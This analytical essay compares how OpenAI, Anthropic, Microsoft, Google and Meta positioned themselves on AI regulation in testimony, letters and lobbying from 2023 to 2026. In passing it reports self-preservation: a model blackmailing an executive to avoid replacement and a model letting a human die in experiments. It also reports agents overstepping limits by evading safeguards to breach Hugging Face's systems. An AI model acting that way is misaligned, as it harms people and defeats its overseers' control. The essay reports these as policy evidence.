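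Altman used the word "disastrous" in reply to Cruz, who had just said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. Cruz had also attacked SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, as a plan for a "California DMV" to register them. No witness corrected him when he described the bill as overwhelmingly defeated, though the legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), an unofficial text of the hearing on the news site Tech Policy Press, Cruz then asked "How harmful would it be to winning the race for AI" if the United States followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

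His reasons were that AI depends on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that American companies would fall behind if they faced stricter rules on training data than their foreign rivals, or could not build data centres, make chips and offer the products people wanted. He also said he was nervous about standards being set too early, though he was happy for a government body to adopt standards that the industry had worked out. His reasons had little to do with licensing, and he didn't say whether the most powerful models should still need a licence.

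In a summary above the transcript, Lima-Strong writes that Altman applied the word to proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems before rolling them out". That description is broader than Cruz's question because it includes laws that would require developers to test their own models without giving any official the power to block a release. Someone relying on the summary would record a sharper reversal than the transcript supports.

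Altman was milder with other senators. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, needed to set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. Brian Schatz, another Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient for now. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". John Hickenlooper asked whether independent evaluations, "done voluntarily", could help validate a company's own tests, and Altman agreed that outside testing was an important part of OpenAI's process.

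| Part of the 2023 plan | Position in May 2023 | Position in May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing above a threshold | In favour | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" | Probable reversal |
| Power to revoke a licence | In favour | Not discussed | Silence |
| Safety standards | A model must meet them before release | Industry should work out standards first, and government may then adopt them | Narrowing |
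| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Compulsory | Compulsory tests not discussed | Silence |
| Independent audits | Compulsory | Useful as a voluntary practice | Silence on compulsion |
| International standards | The United States should lead in setting them | Other countries should adopt American technology | Silence |

Licensing is the clearest change, because a company that needs a licence to release a model needs government approval first. The verdict is only "probable" because Cruz used the word "heavy-handed" in his question, so Altman could have been objecting to how burdensome the process was rather than to needing approval.

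The change on standards is harder to judge. Cantwell was thinking partly of technical standards like the ones that made the internet work, and she mentioned HTTP and TCP/IP. Later in the hearing, Altman said that AI might need a new protocol of similar importance. Someone could consistently want industry to write protocols that let systems communicate and government to write tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since the two have little to do with each other. But Altman did not make that distinction, and in 2025 he spoke about standards in general as something for companies to settle first.

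Hickenlooper's question about audits included the word "voluntarily," so Altman's yes doesn't show whether he still wanted compulsory audits or had dropped the idea.

### Did he follow the politics?

One explanation is that Altman told each committee what its majority wanted to hear. In May 2023, Blumenthal opened by calling for compulsory testing and disclosure of known risks, and Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. In May 2025, Cruz opened by attacking President Biden's executive order on AI and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. That criticism also fitted Altman's earlier testimony. Altman endorsed what Cruz had said about innovation and the internet, and said he didn't want to live in Europe either.

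Altman's remarks about the internet support this explanation. In 2023 Durbin recalled that the government's attitude to online platforms had been to get out of the way, and said he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome. Altman replied, "Me, either." In 2025 he told Tim Sheehy, a Republican, that he wanted "an approach like the internet", which had led to great flourishing, and added, "We need that again." The two answers can be reconciled, since Durbin was talking about harms such as child exploitation and Sheehy about how to get companies to build in America. (Altman also told another senator in 2025 that the internet age had not done a particularly good job of protecting children.) But with both Durbin and Sheehy, he shared the questioner's view of how light regulation had turned out.

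Altman didn't agree with every senator, though. He proposed a licensing agency to Kennedy after Kennedy had said he wasn't sure he agreed with another witness's proposal for government safety reviews. In 2025 Cantwell plainly hoped to hear that NIST should set standards, and Altman was the only witness who didn't say yes, though he may have been following the majority party.

The other explanation is that the two answers concern different rules. Altman's 2023 plan covered only future models above a threshold and spared small developers, whereas Cruz asked about a heavy-handed, European-style process. Altman told Eric Schmitt that OpenAI's new features often reached European users late because of a "long process before a model can go out". He had also worried about overregulation in 2023. When Peter Welch asked him then about the perils of a new agency, the first he named was slowing American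 industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead.

This explanation fits poorly with what Altman said about timing. In 2023 he justified licensing on the grounds that AGI was approaching, though he said he wasn't sure how far off it was. Two years later he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his own account, then, the reason for licensing had become more pressing. Yet he didn't mention licensing in his prepared statement, where he could write what he liked, or in his answer to Schatz, who had just said that he knew of nobody on the committee proposing European-style approval. Altman could easily have answered that a narrow licence for the most powerful models would be different.

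Altman's answer to Schatz is also the best evidence that he had changed his mind. He said he had become more worried about regulation "as I've learned more about how the world works", though this is a vague reason. The difference between the rules probably explains some, but not most, of the contrast between the two hearings.

Altman's reason for changing his position is much harder to establish. He would have given roughly the same testimony in May 2025 whether he had sincerely come to fear regulation or wanted to please the new majority. Evidence that he argued against licensing before the 2024 election, when Democrats still held the White House and the Senate, would make sincerity more likely. So would evidence that he defended strict rules to Republicans afterwards.

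### Microsoft's Brad Smith

Smith testified in September 2023, a few days after Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. The framework included a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. Smith welcomed it and supported licences for advanced models and high-risk uses under an independent agency. He also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, so that people could always stop it.

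In May 2025, Cruz asked the other witnesses to respond briefly to the question Altman had answered about prior approval. Smith agreed with Altman and warned that "pre-approval requirements", including any set by states, would slow innovation. The last question of the hearing was about stopping states from regulating AI for ten years or otherwise overriding their laws. Smith replied that letting the federal government lead would help the industry, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews".

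Nobody asked Smith how a pre-release review differed from pre-approval. If officials could block a release, he was asking for something very like what he had just opposed, but if they could only examine the model and comment on it, he had given up on licensing. The second reading is more natural, and it means he kept part of licensing's purpose, since federal officials would still look at models before release. Alternatively, he may have been worried mainly about needing approval from fifty states, since he singled them out.

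Smith kept more of his 2023 position than Altman did. He said that NIST should have a role in standards, though he thought industry bodies would usually create them first. He told Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, that the United States could not influence other countries' rules if it did nothing, and that "You must do something." (The transcript wrongly puts Young's questions under Cruz's name. Anyone who sorted it by speaker would find Cruz arguing for the kind of standards he had attacked earlier that morning.)

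Smith also raised catastrophic misuse unprompted. When Cruz asked what should replace the Biden administration's limits on exporting AI chips, Smith said that data centres abroad should have to meet security conditions that rule out using a model to create a pandemic, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon.

### Anthropic in 2023 and 2025

Amodei testified in July 2023 beside the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. He sorted the risks of AI by when they might arrive. He said that bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation were already here. In the medium term, people could misuse AI systems as the systems became better at science and engineering. In the long term, truly autonomous models might threaten humanity. Amodei has estimated the probability of catastrophe in interviews, but he gave no figure in his opening remarks.

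He spent most of his time on the medium term, particularly biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people can't find in textbooks or through Google, and he said this helped protect the public. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI could supply that knowledge. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Amodei said existing tools could fill in some of the steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued on its current path, he saw a substantial risk that systems could fill in all of them within two to three years, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

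That period ended in July 2026. He predicted what AI systems would be able to do, so the absence of a large attack would not prove him wrong.

Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the models stored on companies' servers. He also wanted new models to face "a rigorous battery of safety tests before they can be released", including tests by outside experts and by national security specialists in government. Finally, he asked for money to improve the tests, because the science behind them was in its infancy. He did not use the word "licence" in these remarks, although Bengio did in his. But requiring a model to pass a test involving the government before release is a form of prior approval, and it would be fairly close to what Altman had proposed two months earlier.

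Clark's testimony appears in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. He thought companies could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. He said people might misuse these systems, and the systems might act in ways their makers didn't intend.

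Clark illustrated the second risk with one of Anthropic's experiments. Researchers had asked the company's most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace the model with another system, and that this executive was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly when tested, but that Anthropic had not yet seen this behaviour outside extreme experiments.

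He then asked Congress to strengthen export controls on advanced chips, fund federal testing of AI models through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and speed up the use of AI across government.

Much of this matches what Amodei had said. Both men expected very capable systems within a few years, warned about biological weapons and said AI might act against human wishes. Both also wanted tighter control of chips and more federal money for testing.

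The main change concerns models that fail a safety test. Amodei had wanted to keep them from the public. In his spoken recommendations, Clark asked only for the government to have the ability to test. He later told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that a federal framework could be based on transparency and on measures to strengthen companies' safety and security. This is best described as a narrowing of Anthropic's position, since the government would need the ability to test before it could make tests compulsory, and Clark didn't argue against compulsory tests. But a representative who heard only Clark would not have learned that Anthropic's chief executive had once told senators that models should have to pass safety tests before release.

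Clark also described less of a tradeoff between safety and speed than Amodei had. Amodei said that controlling the supply chain would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards" without losing its lead, which implies that the standards would slow development somewhat. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, asked Clark how far a focus on safety might hurt America's chances in the race. Clark compared safety measures to seat belts and airbags, which had helped to sell cars, and said, "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here." Both statements could be true, because voluntary testing may have slowed development very little up to 2025, while strict compulsory standards might slow it more.

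Clark was also more reassuring when answering questions than in his opening statement, where he had called the blackmail experiment emblematic of the risk that powerful AI presents. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried about it, Clark said, "You shouldn't be worried", because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Publishing the research gives Congress reason to expect that it will hear about a danger, but doesn't show that anyone knows how to remove it.

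Clark differed from Altman on state laws. Altman had told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that a patchwork of state rules would be "quite bad", and he asked for a single federal framework with a light touch. Clark also preferred a federal framework, but he told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that the country should keep the option of acting at state level if Congress didn't pass one. The two spoke for different companies, so their disagreement doesn't make either company inconsistent. But Clark's answer shows that a witness before a Republican-led committee in 2025 could decline to support a ban on state laws.

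### How much a witness's silence shows

The majority party chooses a hearing's title and most of its witnesses, and members decide what to ask. In May 2025 Sheehy joked about the killer machines of the *Terminator* films and asked the witnesses to say, in five words or fewer, what they needed from the government to win the race. Most later questions were about electricity, permits, chips and exports. Near the end John Fetterman, a Democrat, asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself beyond human understanding. Altman said that he felt "small next to it" and that people should approach it with humility and some caution. Fetterman did not press him on what could go wrong.

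Even in 2023, when senators were eager to hear about risk, they nearly missed Altman's views on catastrophe. Blumenthal read out Altman's old line about superhuman machine intelligence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. Without Marcus's remark, Altman would have seemed to leave out catastrophic risk, though Blumenthal's question had steered him towards jobs.

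Amodei had just warned of large-scale biological attacks when Blumenthal, in his first question, asked the panel about threats to the 2024 election. Amodei talked about deepfakes, propaganda and watermarks. Hawley then asked him how much of Anthropic Google owned. A researcher who coded only those answers would conclude that Anthropic's main concern was misinformation.

Witnesses can also give plainer answers under repeated questioning. At the House hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described another Anthropic experiment, in which a model could save itself from replacement by letting a human die. He asked Clark whether the model had done so. Clark first said that the company put its models through extreme scenarios and that they sometimes took actions researchers then needed to study, but he answered "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him.

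So an omission from an oral answer is weak evidence that a witness's view has changed. An omission from a prepared statement is more informative, because the company decides what goes into it. Clark raised the blackmail experiment in his opening statement at a hearing about beating China. Altman could have raised loss of control in the same way seven weeks earlier. His omission shows what he wanted to stress to that committee, but he may have been just as worried as before.

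The Senate's closed forum on AI risk in December 2023 is a useful comparison because its subject was long-term risk and how to prevent doomsday scenarios. Kaplan and Madry wrote their statements for that subject, and senators' questions could not change what the statements covered. If either man had left out loss of control, the omission would have been much more telling than Altman's at a hearing about competitiveness. But a warning in those statements is weaker evidence of what a company chooses to emphasise, because the organisers had asked for it. Unlike Clark, neither man had to answer follow-up questions in public.

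Differences in emphasis between Madry's statement and Altman's 2025 testimony could reflect the change in speaker, subject, audience or date rather than a reversal by OpenAI. Altman's own two appearances make a better comparison because the speaker is the same, though the subject, audience and date still differ.

At a hearing in May 2025, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, reminded Altman of a private meeting in his office the year before. According to Peters, Altman had said that upwards of 70% of jobs could be "limited" (possibly a transcription error for "eliminated") by AI. Altman didn't dispute the figure, and said nobody knew how fast the change would come but it could be pretty fast. His prepared statement for the hearing describes AI taking over routine tasks so that people can spend more time on work they enjoy, but gives no estimate of job losses.

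## Written submissions and lobbying on AI bills

Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in reply to a question that Cruz had worded, so it is hard to tell exactly what Altman was rejecting. A company's letter about a bill is usually clearer, because the company identifies the clauses it dislikes and often proposes replacements. Readers can compare the letter with the bill to see what would have remained if lawmakers had granted every request.

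Letters are also imperfect evidence, because a company gives the reasons it thinks will persuade, and these may not be its main reasons. Bills change while companies are writing about them, so a fair reader compares each letter with the version of the bill its writer had seen. Many letters never become public, or become public only when a journalist asks for them.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes strict transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements on "high-risk" systems. In 2022, while the EU was still drafting the law, OpenAI tried to keep its general-purpose models out of that category. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this effort, based on European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

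Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. It argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could put the model to high-risk uses. OpenAI made three main requests:

- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would class generative AI as high risk if its output could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
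- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It also placed lighter duties, including risk assessments, on a new category of "foundation models", which OpenAI said it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying affected the text.

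The lobbying contradicts Altman's public calls for regulation less than Perrigo's contrast between them suggests. The white paper came eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and dealt with GPT-3, an existing product, while the licensing he proposed was for future systems.

OpenAI's argument for the exemption is harder to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony. The company described its own precautions as "industry-leading" and suggested that they should count against a high-risk label. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed this up as "trust us to self-regulate". In 2023 Altman told senators that independent experts should check companies' work, although he was talking about more powerful models. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request, on a draft that had since changed a great deal.

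In May 2023, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

### What Anthropic asked California to change

SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, is a better test because it was aimed at the catastrophic risks that company leaders had been warning about. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill as it stood that summer covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used about ten times as much computing power as any existing model. Developers would have to assess the risks of these models and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Outside audits would begin in 2028, and a new state office,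 the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system.

The bill was much like Altman's 2023 plan, with safety duties and audits for very large future models and none for small developers. Unlike his plan, it did not require a licence.

Anthropic (2024) said in a seven-page letter on July 23 that it did not support the bill as written, but committed to supporting it if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. Its main objection was that the state could sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic said the science was too young for that. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety framework, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It warned that officials with no experience building such models might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe.

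Anthropic preferred an approach based on deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it, and the state could punish them for lying about it. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so owes the public some care.

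After lawmakers amended the bill in August, Anthropic (2024) sent California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a letter that Amodei signed on August 21. The two letters show what the company asked for and what it thought it got.

| Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | August version, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| State can sue over a weak safety plan before any harm | Allow such suits only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Much narrower, but the attorney general can still seek court orders before harm |
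| New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to another state agency |
| Cloud providers must identify large customers | Remove | Not addressed |
| Companies report safety incidents within 72 hours | Allow 15 days | Deadline still too short |
| Broad whistleblower protections | Limit them to false statements and breaches of the safety plan, and leave out contractors | Still too broad |

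Without endorsing the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this.

Anthropic described the danger of AI consistently in its testimony and its July 2024 letter. The letter cites Amodei's Senate testimony from a year earlier and says that models will probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. The company's position on regulation was less consistent. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass safety tests before release, with government specialists among the testers. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote of a company's safety plan that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it".

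The immaturity of the science only partly explains the change, because Amodei had already told senators in 2023 that the science was in its infancy. Anthropic did have new evidence, having since found its own framework harder to apply than expected. It could also say that it trusted federal security experts more than a new office in Sacramento. But most of the July letter's arguments against prescriptive rules would apply equally to a federal agency.

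The August letter suggests that Anthropic was postponing strict rules more than rejecting them. Amodei wrote that a prescriptive framework might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew what worked. In July 2026, a little under two years later, Anthropic called for governments to be able to verify safety claims and block dangerous models. A change of position is much easier to believe when a company has said in advance when it expects to make one, which companies seldom do.

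Amodei expected serious misuse in perhaps one to three years, however, so on his own estimates the danger could arrive before the strict rules did. ControlAI makes a similar point by contrasting his warning of large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying against enforcement in California. Anthropic would answer that bad rules might not prevent the misuse and could discredit better ones. ControlAI's accusation that Anthropic lobbied against audits is weaker. In its August letter, Anthropic worried that vague wording could lead auditors to focus on the wrong things, but it also named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

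### OpenAI's case for federal rules, and the reply

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day, August 21, to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of specialists. He said a single set of federal rules, unlike a "patchwork of state laws," would support innovation and help the United States shape global standards. Kwon warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should stick to problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

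Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener as saying the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But he didn't call any of the required tests or safety plans a mistake, and he proposed no amendments.

Kwon's preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's testimony, in which Altman asked Congress, not the states, for a licensing agency. The federal bills OpenAI supported are less consistent with that testimony. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had introduced bills "to regulate frontier AI models" (the most advanced ones), and gave as an example the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed. He described that bill as giving congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal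 testing body. He also named a bill to widen access to computing for research and another on AI education. As he described them, none of the three would require a company to test a model, submit to an audit or hold back a dangerous release, all of which Altman had asked for in 2023.

Two former OpenAI employees responded the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They called the federal efforts Kwon had cited "woefully inadequate" and said OpenAI knew this. They pointed out that OpenAI and other developers had already accepted most of the bill's requirements as voluntary commitments, so the main difference was that California could enforce them. They also argued that nobody could wait for Congress to act, and that any law it did pass could override California's.

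This last argument is the hardest for OpenAI to answer. A state law doesn't stop Congress from passing a better one, so preferring federal rules is not a reason to have no rules in the meantime. OpenAI could say that state laws are costly to comply with even for a few years and that Congress might never replace them. According to Digital Trends, it instead replied that the pair had mischaracterised its position, and it repeated its case for federal policy.

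Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the predicted exodus was a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it was headquartered. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had also talked about leaving Europe but stayed.

In his letter of the same date, Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory handle national security risks best, but doubted that Congress would act "in the necessary window of time". Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models.

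### Google, Meta and the trade associations

Google told California lawmakers that an AI bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as had Altman and Amodei. His signature raises the question of which law Google would accept, though it didn't commit the company to this one.

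Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent the company's letter in June 2024. He said that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, his main objections were that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", meaning developers who let anyone download and modify their models, and that it required companies to meet standards that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing.

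Sherman's letter fits Meta's business, which at the time depended on releasing models openly. It is also easier to reconcile with Meta's earlier claims than Google's and OpenAI's letters are with theirs. The Assembly committee's list of prominent signatories to the extinction statement includes the heads of three rival laboratories but nobody from Meta. Sherman and Anthropic agreed that the science of safety testing was immature. Anthropic concluded that companies should write their own plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a disaster, whereas Sherman saw the lack of standards as a reason not to legislate in this way.

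The Markup also found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters. Anthropic, which was much friendlier to the bill, asked lawmakers to narrow those protections.

Trade associations were blunter. NetChoice (2024), whose members include Google and Meta, joined a veto request that dismissed the bill's mass-casualty harms: "These harms are theoretical." No one had yet used such a model to kill large numbers of people, but company leaders had been warning about future models. The sentence isn't Google's own, but an association partly funded by Google was telling Newsom that a risk was theoretical after the head of Google's AI laboratory had ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war.

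The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical", but said SB 1047 had "missed the mark entirely". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### 2025: the White House plan and two state laws

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In March, OpenAI responded by proposing a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with companies getting relief from state AI laws in return. In its earlier letter on SB 1047, OpenAI had argued only that safety rules should be federal. The March proposal also made the federal arrangement optional, which is much less strict than requiring licenses from a federal agency.

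OpenAI had already expressed much the same preference in its response, so Altman's answer to Cruz when he testified two months later was probably not a slip. It's harder to say whether OpenAI held this view before the 2024 election. In Kwon's letter, OpenAI opposed a safety bill on grounds of competitiveness while Democrats still held the White House, which suggests it didn't simply follow the new majority. But Kwon also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, and he didn't argue against licensing.

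In its response, Anthropic forecast very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to build its capacity to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and improve security at AI laboratories, but it did not ask for compulsory tests before release. Clark's testimony in June followed the same pattern, so the difference between him and Amodei reflected company policy and not just what he had time to say. Google asked for federal rules on frontier models that would override state rules.

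Senator Scott Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from his office, says the bill would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and would protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, writing that the choice was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

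SB 53 contained much of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, and Anthropic's endorsement shows that its earlier calls for a better bill were not just a way to defeat SB 1047. But the bill left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic was therefore repeating its own point when it said in July 2026 that transparency was insufficient. The speed of recent progress may explain why it raised the point again, but it had known about the problem when it endorsed SB 53.

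OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor campaigned openly against it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal was consistent with OpenAI's dislike of a patchwork of state rules, and it would also have let a company meet a legal duty by signing a voluntary agreement.

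New York's RAISE Act, another law on safety plans and incident reports for frontier models, followed in December 2025. Clark had said in June that Anthropic had no official position on the bill, but that he worried about its breadth and its effect on smaller companies. After amendments, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law but said they would still prefer a federal one. This was a clear shift for OpenAI, because Kwon had argued in August 2024 that states should leave frontier models to the federal government.

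### Federal law in 2026

By 2026 members of Congress were drafting the federal rules that companies had said they preferred. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft in June that would override state laws for three years. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

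In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and give the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators were divided over how far to go.

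Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, which they thought might let the industry police itself. OpenAI was the most supportive company. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had just called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". OpenAI asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting.

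That list restores much of Altman's 2023 plan. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March 2025 proposal for a voluntary partnership, or with Altman's statement two months later that he didn't think the country needed NIST to set standards. The list still omits licensing, but if OpenAI went on to support a bill that let the government block a model, it would be accepting something close to the prior approval that Altman had called disastrous.

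OpenAI had new facts to justify a change. In July its agents had got around their safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also put OpenAI under pressure. On September 9, the day before Lehane's statement was reported, Josh Hawley wrote to Altman to demand documents about the breach. Because the new evidence and the scrutiny came together, we can't tell from the timing which one led OpenAI to change.

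Anthropic's scepticism may seem inconsistent with its call in July for the power to block dangerous models, since the Senate draft reportedly included one. It may have thought that the power was too weak, or that it didn't justify losing the state laws. A letter listing requested changes, like the one Anthropic sent to Sacramento in 2024, would settle such questions, but press reports of who supports a set of talks don't.

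The talks did not settle the matter. In October Maria Cantwell, who had asked Altman about NIST the year before, published her own framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out its six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. The framework includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

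### Wanting regulation while opposing the bill

OpenAI, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce all told lawmakers in 2024 that they shared the aims of SB 1047 but opposed the bill. These positions are consistent, since an organization can support a bill's aims and still think it is badly written or puts the wrong agency in charge. However, a company that wanted no regulation at all could send the same letter.

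To credibly claim that it wants regulation, a company would have to support a specific bill that contains the kind of rule it says it wants, while that bill might still pass. If no such bill existed, it could publish its own wording. It could also say in advance which amendments would win its support, and then support the bill if lawmakers made them. A company that objects only to state action should back a federal bill at least as strong as the state law it wants to override. Until that bill passes, the company would need a good reason to prefer no law to a state one.

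Anthropic had already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little that the company wasn't doing, while rivals with weaker practices had more to change. The endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic wanted transparency rules, but weaker evidence of whether it would accept a rule that delayed one of its own products.

Anthropic does fairly well on this test for SB 1047. It listed its conditions and moved from opposition to qualified approval after lawmakers met some of them. OpenAI does badly in 2024 because it proposed no amendments and none of the federal bills it named would have imposed comparable duties. Its record is better in 2026, when it supported SB 315 in Illinois and the Senate talks. The more important test will be whether it supports a final federal text that still includes the power to block a model. Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 without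 offering to support a comparable bill.

Objections that the science is immature need a time limit, because otherwise companies can raise them indefinitely. At a New York hearing in January 2026, on a bill about discrimination by AI systems, the Business Software Alliance argued that outside audits were unreliable because standards were still developing. Anthropic and Meta had said roughly the same about safety tests in 2024. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) records that industry witnesses at the New York hearing also claimed both that existing law was adequate and that the country needed a national standard. Senator Michelle Hinchey told them that the two claims could not both be true. They could be if the witnesses meant that they preferred no new law, with a single national law as their second choice, but in that case they were not really asking for a national standard.

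### Lobbyists and campaign money

Companies also lobby in ways that are less visible than letters. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google had 45. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the 31 biggest clients, each of which had at least 28.

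Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosure forms for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicles" and "data centers". Their count of lobbyists therefore includes people working for hospitals and carmakers, and most of these lobbyists also handle other subjects. It misses lobbyists who used only vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure". Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbying, counting each lobbyist once per client.

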